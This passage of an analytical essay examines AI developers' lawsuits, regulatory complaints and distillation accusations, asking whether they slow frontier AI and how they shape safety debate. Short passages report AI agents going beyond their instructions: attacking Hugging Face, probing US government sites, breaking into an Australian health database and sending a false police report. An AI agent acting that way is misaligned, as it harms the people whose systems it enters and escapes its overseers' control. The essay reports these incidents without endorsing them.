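If the report is right, Google wanted to host OpenAI's models itself so that its customers wouldn't also have to use Microsoft's servers. Exclusive control of a scarce input is a standard way to raise rivals' costs, so Google had a serious argument as well as a commercial interest.

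Holmes reports in *Microsoft's AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that the FTC was already asking Microsoft's rivals about the OpenAI deal, and that Google made its request only after the FTC approached it. Competitors often influence competition authorities this way, because officials need people who know the market and the target's rivals are the obvious people to ask.

The FTC can also compel a company's rivals to provide information. In early 2026 it sent such demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). A company that complains to the agency therefore avoids discovery by its rival but may still have to give the agency its own files.

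Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity in October 2025 as part of the restructuring, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host the main service through which other businesses connect to OpenAI's models, so Google got only part of what it reportedly wanted. The change came from negotiation, not an FTC order. OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier could easily provide, which would explain the change even if Google had no influence on it.

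OpenAI considered complaining about Microsoft too. In June 2025 the two companies were negotiating OpenAI's restructuring, which needed Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft*, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which they saw as a "nuclear option". The plan could have included seeking a federal review of the contract and running a public campaign, according to Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports* (2025).

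Nobody has reported that OpenAI made the complaint or threatened Microsoft with it directly, but Microsoft knew about the threat once the newspaper published the story.

A threat to file a complaint is useful only if the other side would pay to avoid the complaint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complaint by OpenAI would have cost Microsoft $5 billion in legal work, delays and concessions, and that Microsoft saw a 20% chance of it happening. Avoiding that risk would have been worth $1 billion to Microsoft. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that was 0.2% of the company, far less than the 27% that Microsoft received.

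The threat would have given OpenAI far more leverage if Microsoft feared that regulators might cancel the whole contract. Regulators were already investigating Microsoft, and OpenAI, as its partner, would have been an unusually damaging witness. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and computing power, so complaining could have hurt OpenAI badly too.

OpenAI was more open about its approach to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. On 24 September 2025, the company met the office of Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief. It described "difficulties" in competing with entrenched companies and asked regulators to stop large platforms from locking in customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025). It also said access to key data was essential for competition.

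The Commission's minutes of its meeting with OpenAI named no other company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets* reports that the meeting wasn't a formal complaint, and that an unnamed source told Bloomberg OpenAI's competition concerns were about Google, Microsoft and Apple. OpenAI said it had only repeated what it says in public, particularly about the antitrust cases against Google (Reuters' *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (2025)).

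If the source is right, OpenAI complained about Apple's power a month after Musk's companies accused OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise chatbots. The complaint is compatible with the accusation, since a company can resent a powerful partner it depends on. No one has publicly traced any Commission action to the meeting.

### Accusing Chinese developers

American developers have had much more success complaining about Chinese companies. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, and argued that the Chinese government could force it to manipulate its models. That risk is a reason to be careful about using the models, but it applies to every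 company in China and isn't evidence that the state runs DeepSeek.

OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to The News, OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect its models' answers for distillation. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to the allegations.

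Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Account data traced to particular researchers; shared payment methods and timing |
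| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Account data matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Account data, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and that other companies had confirmed some of the findings. None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

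This is fairly good evidence that people at these companies used Claude in ways Anthropic forbids, though outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic published its conclusions but not its logs. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for only about 1% of them.

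Distillation is also common, as Anthropic acknowledges. xAI has also accused Chinese companies of it, according to Mahmood's congressional testimony in April 2026. Later that month, Musk testified that xAI had "partly" used it on OpenAI's models. The alleged use of fraudulent accounts is a better reason to object than distillation itself.

American companies had practical reasons to go to the US government instead of suing. The clearest wrong is breaking the terms of service, and a US court would have trouble making a company in China pay damages for that. A lawsuit would also let the defendant's lawyers ask where the American company got its own training data.

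The US government acted within ten weeks of OpenAI's memo. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require official assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to promote information sharing among US developers, help them detect distillation and look for ways to punish it. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios didn't name any company in it, according to Even Keel News (2026).

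China's embassy in Washington objected that the US was suppressing Chinese companies without justification, Michigan Public (2026) reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called the accusations a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress.

These complaints about DeepSeek probably worked because the US government already wanted to stay ahead of China. Bonta and Jennings had to choose between American companies, some of them large employers in California, whereas DeepSeek has no constituency in Congress. It probably also helped that the complainants, who usually disagree with one another, agreed this time.

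Anthropic used its accusation to argue for keeping limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, saying that distilling at scale requires them. The national security case for these limits may well be right. The limits are also close to the ideal way to raise a rival's costs in Salop and Scheffman's theory, because they make computing power scarcer for Chinese developers and cost Anthropic almost nothing. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so most of the lost sales fall on chip makers such as Nvidia.

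## Whether these tactics slow AI development

A lawsuit between two American companies normally slows only the defendant, whereas limits on chip sales slow every developer in China at once. These disputes give safety researchers more time only if they delay the date when the first developer reaches a given capability, and slowing OpenAI alone may not delay it.

### Slowing one developer and slowing the frontier

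Suppose developer A would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and developer B in 15. If a lawsuit delays A by two months, the capability arrives two months later, because A still reaches it first. If the lawsuit delays A by six months, the capability arrives only three months later, because B reaches it in month 15. A lawsuit that slows only A can therefore delay the capability by at most A's lead over B.

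If the suit delays A by a months and B by b months, the capability arrives in month min(12 + a, 15 + b).

| Effect on A | Effect on B | Who arrives first | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months later | None | A, month 14 | 2 months |
| 6 months later | None | B, month 15 | 3 months |
| 6 months later | 1 month later | B, month 16 | 4 months |
| 6 months later | 4 months sooner | B, month 11 | Minus 1 month |

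B might reach the capability late if it brought the suit, since suing also takes up the plaintiff's time and money, or early if A's engineers, customers and investors move to B. In the last row, the suit seriously damages A and makes the capability arrive a month earlier.

A's lead is also useful for safety, because a developer that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on extra testing and still be first. If a lawsuit delays it by two months, it has only one month left for that testing and a stronger reason to skip it.

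Delaying a defendant that isn't in the lead doesn't slow progress at the frontier. Some of the suits could also succeed completely without delaying a model. Apple's suit, for example, concerns a consumer device, and an engineer barred from working on circuit boards would not have been training the next version of ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's growth during the lawsuits

OpenAI kept raising money, buying computing power and releasing models throughout the disputes.

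| Period | Legal events | OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|
| Feb to Oct 2024 | Musk sues, withdraws and sues again | GPT-4o in May; o1-preview in September; $6.6 billion raised at a $157 billion valuation in October |
| Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | Musk seeks an injunction and bids for the nonprofit's assets | $500 billion Stargate data centre plan in January; GPT-4.5 in February; $40 billion raised at $300 billion in March |
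| Apr to Sept 2025 | OpenAI countersues; Musk's companies file two more suits | o3 in April; GPT-5 in August; preliminary chip deal with Nvidia in September |
| Oct 2025 to Jan 2026 | The restructuring closes; the judge sends Musk's case to a jury | $500 billion valuation; computing deals with AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and Amazon; GPT-5.2 in December |
| Apr to July 2026 | Musk loses at trial; xAI's trade secret suit fails; Apple sues | GPT-5.5 in April; valuation of $852 billion at the time of the trial |

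OpenAI released o3 a week after filing its counterclaims, and GPT-5 five days before the judge allowed them to proceed. These release dates show no sign that the legal work held up its researchers.

OpenAI's legal bills were tiny compared with its spending on computing. The only bill it has put a figure on is the roughly $1 million it is seeking from xAI for a case that ended before discovery. Its October 2025 agreement to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services is about 250,000 times as large. The Musk trial must have cost far more than the xAI case, but even a $100 million bill would equal 0.04% of that agreement.

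A much bigger risk was losing the money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading the March 2025 round, could cut the round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished two months early, but it would have missed the deadline if the judge had granted Musk's injunction and kept it in place until the April 2026 trial. SoftBank might have waived the deadline, and other investors might have replaced the money, since OpenAI's valuation had risen by two thirds in the meantime. Still, this is the one case where a competitor's suit came reasonably close to taking away enough money to buy a great deal of computing power.

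Musk's suit may also have affected OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. A company can't easily sell shares while a court is deciding whether to undo its structure, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes the verdict as removing a significant obstacle. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the listing "remains on track", which suggests OpenAI had been preparing for it all along. No public evidence shows that OpenAI set a date and then moved it because of the suit.

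The lawsuits may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have grown without them. Investors were putting more money into AI generally, which could hide a large loss. For example, if OpenAI would have been worth $950 billion at the time of the trial without the disputes, then they cost it $98 billion, and the table above would look the same.

The obvious company to compare with OpenAI is Anthropic, which is similar but wasn't sued by Musk. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $965 billion around the end of May, overtaking OpenAI's, according to the newsletter GenAI Works (2026). That timing fits the idea that a messy trial drove investors away from OpenAI. But the newsletter also reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to $47 billion between February and May, which would explain most of the increase in valuation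 even without the lawsuits. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the other differences between them.

### How lawsuits could slow risky work

In its 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI wrote that Musk's actions "have taken a toll", and that the restructuring he was trying to stop would help it compete for capital and talent. This isn't very strong evidence, because OpenAI had to allege harm to sue him. It also called itself resilient in the same paragraph.

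The reasoning behind the claim is sound, though. Better models have needed far more computing power, and a developer that can't raise money can't keep up with the increases. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to the same filing.

When disputes make capital more expensive, they slow development only if the company raises less as a result or investors refuse to invest on any terms. Suppose the disputes had led investors to value OpenAI at $285 billion instead of $300 billion in March 2025. To raise $40 billion, it would have had to sell 14.0% of the company instead of 13.3%. Existing shareholders would have lost out, but OpenAI would have had the same $40 billion to spend on chips. SoftBank's deadline therefore mattered more than any general nervousness about Musk.

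Lawsuits also take up management's time. Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified at the trial. A distracted chief executive might put off a decision about a data centre or lose a recruit. But the trial involved only a few of the people who build OpenAI's models, and it also took up the time of the plaintiff, Musk, who spent three days on the stand while running a competing developer.

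The best argument that legal pressure slowed risky work in particular is that OpenAI's restructuring came with conditions. Its safety committee can stop a release, and its directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders on safety. These terms could hold back a dangerous model but not a harmless one, which legal costs can't do. But the two attorneys general negotiated them, and there is little sign that they did so because competitors had complained. The Next Web points out that a ruling undoing the restructuring would have put the enforceability of California's safety conditions in doubt. A win for Musk could therefore have left OpenAI both slower and less constrained.

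### How they could fail or backfire

Musk didn't slow down his own company while he was suing OpenAI. xAI released Grok 3 a week after he bid for OpenAI's assets, and Grok 4 that July. In February 2026 he merged xAI into SpaceX, which gave it a much larger parent to draw on (KQED, 2026). OpenAI alleges in its counterclaims that he wanted to take the technological lead for himself. Whether or not that was his motive, a plaintiff who is trying to catch up has a strong incentive to use the time he gains from a lawsuit to develop his own AI.

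One of Musk's demands would probably have sped up the rest of the industry. His first complaint, in 2024, asked the court to order OpenAI to open its research and technology to the public. In the example, this is like handing A's work to B. It might have been good for competition, and may have been what the founders promised, but it would have shortened the time before several companies had the same capability.

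Other developers can also fill a gap that OpenAI leaves. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told The Philadelphia Inquirer after the verdict that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". Anthropic's growth is strong evidence for this. By mid-2026 Anthropic had the revenue and investors to take on many of the customers and engineers that a badly weakened OpenAI would have lost. In the table's terms, the gap between A and B was small and B had plenty of money, so even a devastating suit against OpenAI would probably have delayed frontier AI development only slightly.

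Pressure to race is harder to measure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). A developer that feels this pressure and expects a competitor to use any delay against it has less reason to pause voluntarily. The lawsuits may have added to this pressure, but nobody has shown that a developer cut a safety test or hurried a release because of a lawsuit.

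### The pauses OpenAI chose

OpenAI stopped training its latest models twice in 2026, and neither pause resulted from a competitor's lawsuit. The first came in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

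Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge on 28 September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. The motion can't have caused the pause, which had already begun. Condon's article appeared two days before the motion, and *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) also puts the pause in the previous week. Some reports still credit the filing, including *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites Reuters and says that OpenAI stopped training after Florida filed. Florida had been suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety since June, so the state may have added to the pressure.

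A few alarming incidents therefore stopped OpenAI, which more than two years of litigation by Musk hadn't done. They stopped only OpenAI, however, so the limit in the example still applies. If Anthropic or Google was close behind and kept going, the frontier advanced almost as fast as before.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together in state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want all five developers to stop, and because none of the plaintiffs builds AI models, they have nothing to gain from one developer falling behind another.

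According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits are asking for two orders. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had when the suit began. The other would bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The nonprofits' whole argument is about AI's dangers. Musk's trial was about money, control and a charity's purpose, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Gonzalez Rogers didn't want it to become a debate about those dangers.

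The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, the Californian statute that OpenAI used against Musk's bid. Despite its name, the law doesn't require the two sides to be competitors. It lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks some other law. The complaint lists five practices that it calls unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI
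- trying to build artificial general intelligence, or a superintelligence that far exceeds human ability
- putting advanced systems into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- running systems that break into other people's computers
- running systems that their developers may be unable to contain

The complaint also argues that this conduct is a public nuisance. Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at the same time. A polluted river is a typical example, but courts have applied the idea more broadly. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable because they had, decades earlier, promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

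It should be easy to prove that the companies knew of the risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. It also cites the filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. As evidence of actual harm, it cites the attack on Hugging Face and agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

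These incidents support the last two items on the list much better than the first two. A system that breaks into a database has already interfered with somebody's property, and the lead paint was already on people's walls. To stop a company that is still trying to build a more capable model and hasn't yet interfered with anyone's property, the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that harm is likely enough to justify acting in advance.

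The advocacy groups also have to show that they lost money or property themselves, a requirement California voters added to the law in 2004. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the groups say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering a company policy that threatened its mission. The law offers private plaintiffs no damages, which was a drawback for OpenAI but doesn't matter to plaintiffs who want only an injunction.

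A win for the nonprofits could delay the frontier far more than any competitor's suit could. Suppose an order stops both A and B, and C, a developer outside the case, would reach the capability in month 20. The frontier could then slip by up to eight months instead of three. C might be a Chinese company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, or an American one that the nonprofits didn't sue. The delay is still limited by the lead over the next developer, which in this case is the five companies' lead over everyone else.

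A judge would have trouble writing such an order. A model can be better at mathematics and worse at biology, so the order would need a test for "more capable". Someone would then have to run that test on systems that the companies keep secret. If each company's limit were its own best model, the order would preserve the current ranking, and the leader would suffer least. A narrower order against deploying agents that break into computers would be much easier to justify and enforce, although it wouldn't stop training.

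The White House would probably resist a freeze. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that the US would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. On 18 September, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, Huamani reports. The subscribers say the alleged agreement makes their subscriptions worth less, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

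According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by 13 November, and none of the developers had filed a response. No ruling had been reported by early December. Florida's motion against OpenAI was still pending in mid-November.

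## What these tactics do to public debate about AI safety

Unlike the nonprofits that sued in November 2026, Musk competes with the developers he warns about. He has warned about AI for more than a decade and has owned an AI company since 2023. OpenAI cites that company as a reason to distrust his warnings. Disputes between rivals can damage public debate by making every warning sound like a sales tactic. They can also reveal safety evidence that nobody outside the companies would otherwise have seen.

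### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. In its 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI lists his support for the letter among his attacks on the company, arguing that a pause would "stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

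The dates look bad for Musk. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the letter is dated 22 March. He didn't announce xAI until 12 July. OpenAI says he spent the months in between recruiting researchers by promising to create a rival to OpenAI. It also says that a few weeks after the letter, his lawyer demanded OpenAI's confidential documents without mentioning that Musk was building a competitor.

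OpenAI is also right that the pause would have hurt it most. Under a ban on training anything better than GPT-4, a company with no model can keep working to catch up with one that already has GPT-4. If OpenAI had been 14 months ahead of xAI, a six-month pause would have cut its lead to eight. The effect would probably have been smaller in practice, since Altman said that April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Still, Musk should have disclosed xAI when he signed.

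But more than 30,000 other people also signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most respected researchers in the field, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few had commercial interests, such as Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, but the great majority had no AI company to protect. Two months later Altman signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so he evidently agreed with much of the warning, even if he didn't support the pause.

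Musk's fears about AI are also older than xAI. He testified at the 2026 trial that he had met President Obama in 2015 to explain them, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

A warner's motive should affect how much a warning changes a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A neutral expert would issue a warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 67%. A competitor who would gain from a delay might issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, so the competitor's warning should raise the estimate from 20% to only 22%.

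The competitor's warning is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous, but it is no reason to think the model is safer than before. It is a mistake to lower an estimate of the risk to 10% on learning that Musk owns xAI, or to discount Bengio's signature because Musk also signed.

Musk has made the first mistake easier to make. In November 2023, on the day OpenAI agreed to take Altman back after briefly firing him, Musk shared a letter, apparently from unhappy OpenAI employees, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. He said the concerns seemed "worth investigating". OpenAI says the letter was widely recognised as a hoax. Former OpenAI leaders later made some similar complaints about Altman under oath, and anyone who had learned to ignore Musk on the subject might have ignored those complaints too.

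### Safety records as ammunition

In his federal complaint, Musk cited the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. The best known is Jan Leike, who had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. He resigned in May 2024 and, independently of Musk, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so he soon had a commercial interest too, though he had given up a senior job at OpenAI first.

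The jury never saw posts of this kind. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a series that a former OpenAI executive had written on 17 May 2024 about his reasons for leaving, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Leike's posts have the same date. She ruled that the excluded posts were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. Musk's lawyers replied that they wanted to use the posts only to show why he hadn't discovered OpenAI's commercial turn sooner. She rejected this argument because Musk had already said he worked it out in 2023.

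OpenAI responded by telling the court that xAI had scored 0 out of 5 for risk management. The score came from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that graded developers on what they had published about finding and controlling risks. xAI got a zero because it had published nothing useful, not because anyone had tested Grok and found it dangerous. SaferAI gave OpenAI less than half marks in the same assessment. In a separate assessment in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C and xAI a D, although Musk had once donated $10 million to the institute.

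At the trial, OpenAI safety researcher Joshua Achiam testified that he had challenged Musk at a staff meeting in 2018, saying that Musk's plan to pursue artificial general intelligence at Tesla sounded reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a small golden statue of a donkey's backside to commemorate this, and OpenAI's lawyers tried to put it into evidence, but the judge declined it, 凤凰网 reports. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk also admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" were, though xAI issues them.

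One of the more serious charges against xAI came from a former engineer rather than a rival. He sued the company in June 2026, saying it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He now runs a think tank on AI safety.

| Charge | Who used it | Where it came from | The source's own interest |
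|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers left OpenAI over its priorities | Musk | The researchers themselves | Leike soon joined a competitor |
| xAI scored 0 out of 5 for risk management | OpenAI | SaferAI | None known |
| Musk insulted an employee who questioned his safety plans | OpenAI | The employee, under oath | He worked for OpenAI |
| xAI fired an engineer for raising safety concerns | The engineer | His own lawsuit | He wants to win it |

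Only SaferAI's score is fully independent, and it covers documents rather than models. Both companies used outsiders' evidence selectively, but their accusations don't contradict each other. A reader who believed both Musk's accusations against OpenAI and OpenAI's accusations against xAI would probably be closer to the truth than one who believed neither.

### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also suspected that Musk was behind its other critics. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in 2025. The nonprofits included Encode, which had supported Musk's request for an injunction; the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee; the Future of Life Institute; and the San Francisco Foundation, which had petitioned California's attorney general about the restructuring.

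OpenAI's Jason Kwon said Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were working with Encode. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained that the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them", The Decoder reported.

It was reasonable to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk, given his donation. OpenAI had much less reason to suspect the others. Encode says it has never spoken to him. The Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 the previous year, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said Musk would have to be "very thrifty" to be its backer. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Encode also had an obvious motive of its own for filing its brief, since a group that campaigns on AI safety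 would want a charity to keep control of OpenAI.

The subpoenas went well beyond Musk. Kwon published the nine requests to Encode, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces in full amid a good deal of angry commentary. Five of them concerned dealings with Musk, his companies and associates, and in some cases Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute. A sixth covered Musk's bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI. The remaining three asked for:

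- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it
- all documents about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety that Encode was promoting, or about its possible effect on OpenAI

Johnston said the requests he received amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Some had spoken in confidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another recipient, reportedly had to answer requests about two other California bills.

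Kwon said that asking for "all" documents was standard, because lawyers start with broad requests and then negotiate. That is true of lawsuits between large companies. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit such cases but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He added that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

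Answering a subpoena costs much more than sending one. A recipient can object in writing, and the sender must then ask a judge to enforce the request, but the recipient needs a lawyer to object well. Volunteer lawyers saved Encode, which had three staff, between thousands and tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 bill would have taken at least 40% of the Midas Project's annual income. Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason.

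US law gives advocacy groups some protection against demands for their internal information. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership lists, because exposure would frighten people out of joining. The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning in 2010 to the internal messages of a ballot campaign. Encode would therefore have had a strong argument against the request about SB 53 if the request had reached a judge.

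It apparently never did. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, says OpenAI didn't reply. Kwon later said discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. In August 2025, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's takeover plans said he was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting.

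The subpoenas don't seem to have stopped any known recipient. Encode's bill became law that September. Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. The outcry probably hurt OpenAI more than the documents could have helped it.

The subpoenas changed what people talked about. Calvin waited to tell the full story until the governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the press was covering subpoenas instead of OpenAI's restructuring. Months after the restructuring closed, the subpoenas were still among the reasons nonprofit leaders felt uneasy about OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Some smaller groups may have chosen to criticise someone other than OpenAI, and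 they would have had little reason to say so publicly.

### What came out at the trial

The 2026 trial produced sworn evidence about how OpenAI makes safety decisions, which outsiders rarely get. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she also described him as "creating chaos" among executives. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but lying would have risked a perjury charge.

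Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that in 2024 OpenAI dissolved both Superalignment and the team she had worked on, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI offered the members other jobs, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board that fired Altman in 2023 had doubted whether it could trust what he told it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes both women's testimony.

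OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to accept that developing AI takes enormous computing power, which developers have to pay for somehow. She replied that OpenAI needed it for commercial products, but not necessarily for its mission. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI, and that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

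Expert witnesses added little to what was known about OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, considered a claim by Musk's lawyers that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that the claim was true, which the lawyers still had to prove.

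Stuart Russell, who had also signed the pause letter, charged $5,000 an hour. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he told jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, and said the "winner take all" race for artificial general intelligence was itself a threat. He offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices.

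Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's views on extinction. OpenAI's lawyer had objected to his estimate that the risk was 1% to 3% a year over ten years (about 10% to 26% in total), arguing that it had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families, Local News Matters reported. Musk's lawyers said that Russell was only citing industry leaders' estimates. In March the judge let him testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" because it relied on other people's probabilities.

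Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, took this to mean that only the numbers were forbidden, and prepared a slide that mentioned catastrophe. On 30 April the judge told him that Russell couldn't discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, according to Piedmont Exedra. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. She also pointed out that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same field.

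The judge had found in *Pretrial Order No. 2* that Musk's involvement in xAI was "highly relevant" to his credibility and financial incentives. Jurors could therefore hear why Musk might exaggerate the dangers of AI, but not a leading expert on the worst of those dangers. They also couldn't hear that the attorneys general had let the restructuring go ahead, or what safety terms were in California's agreement.

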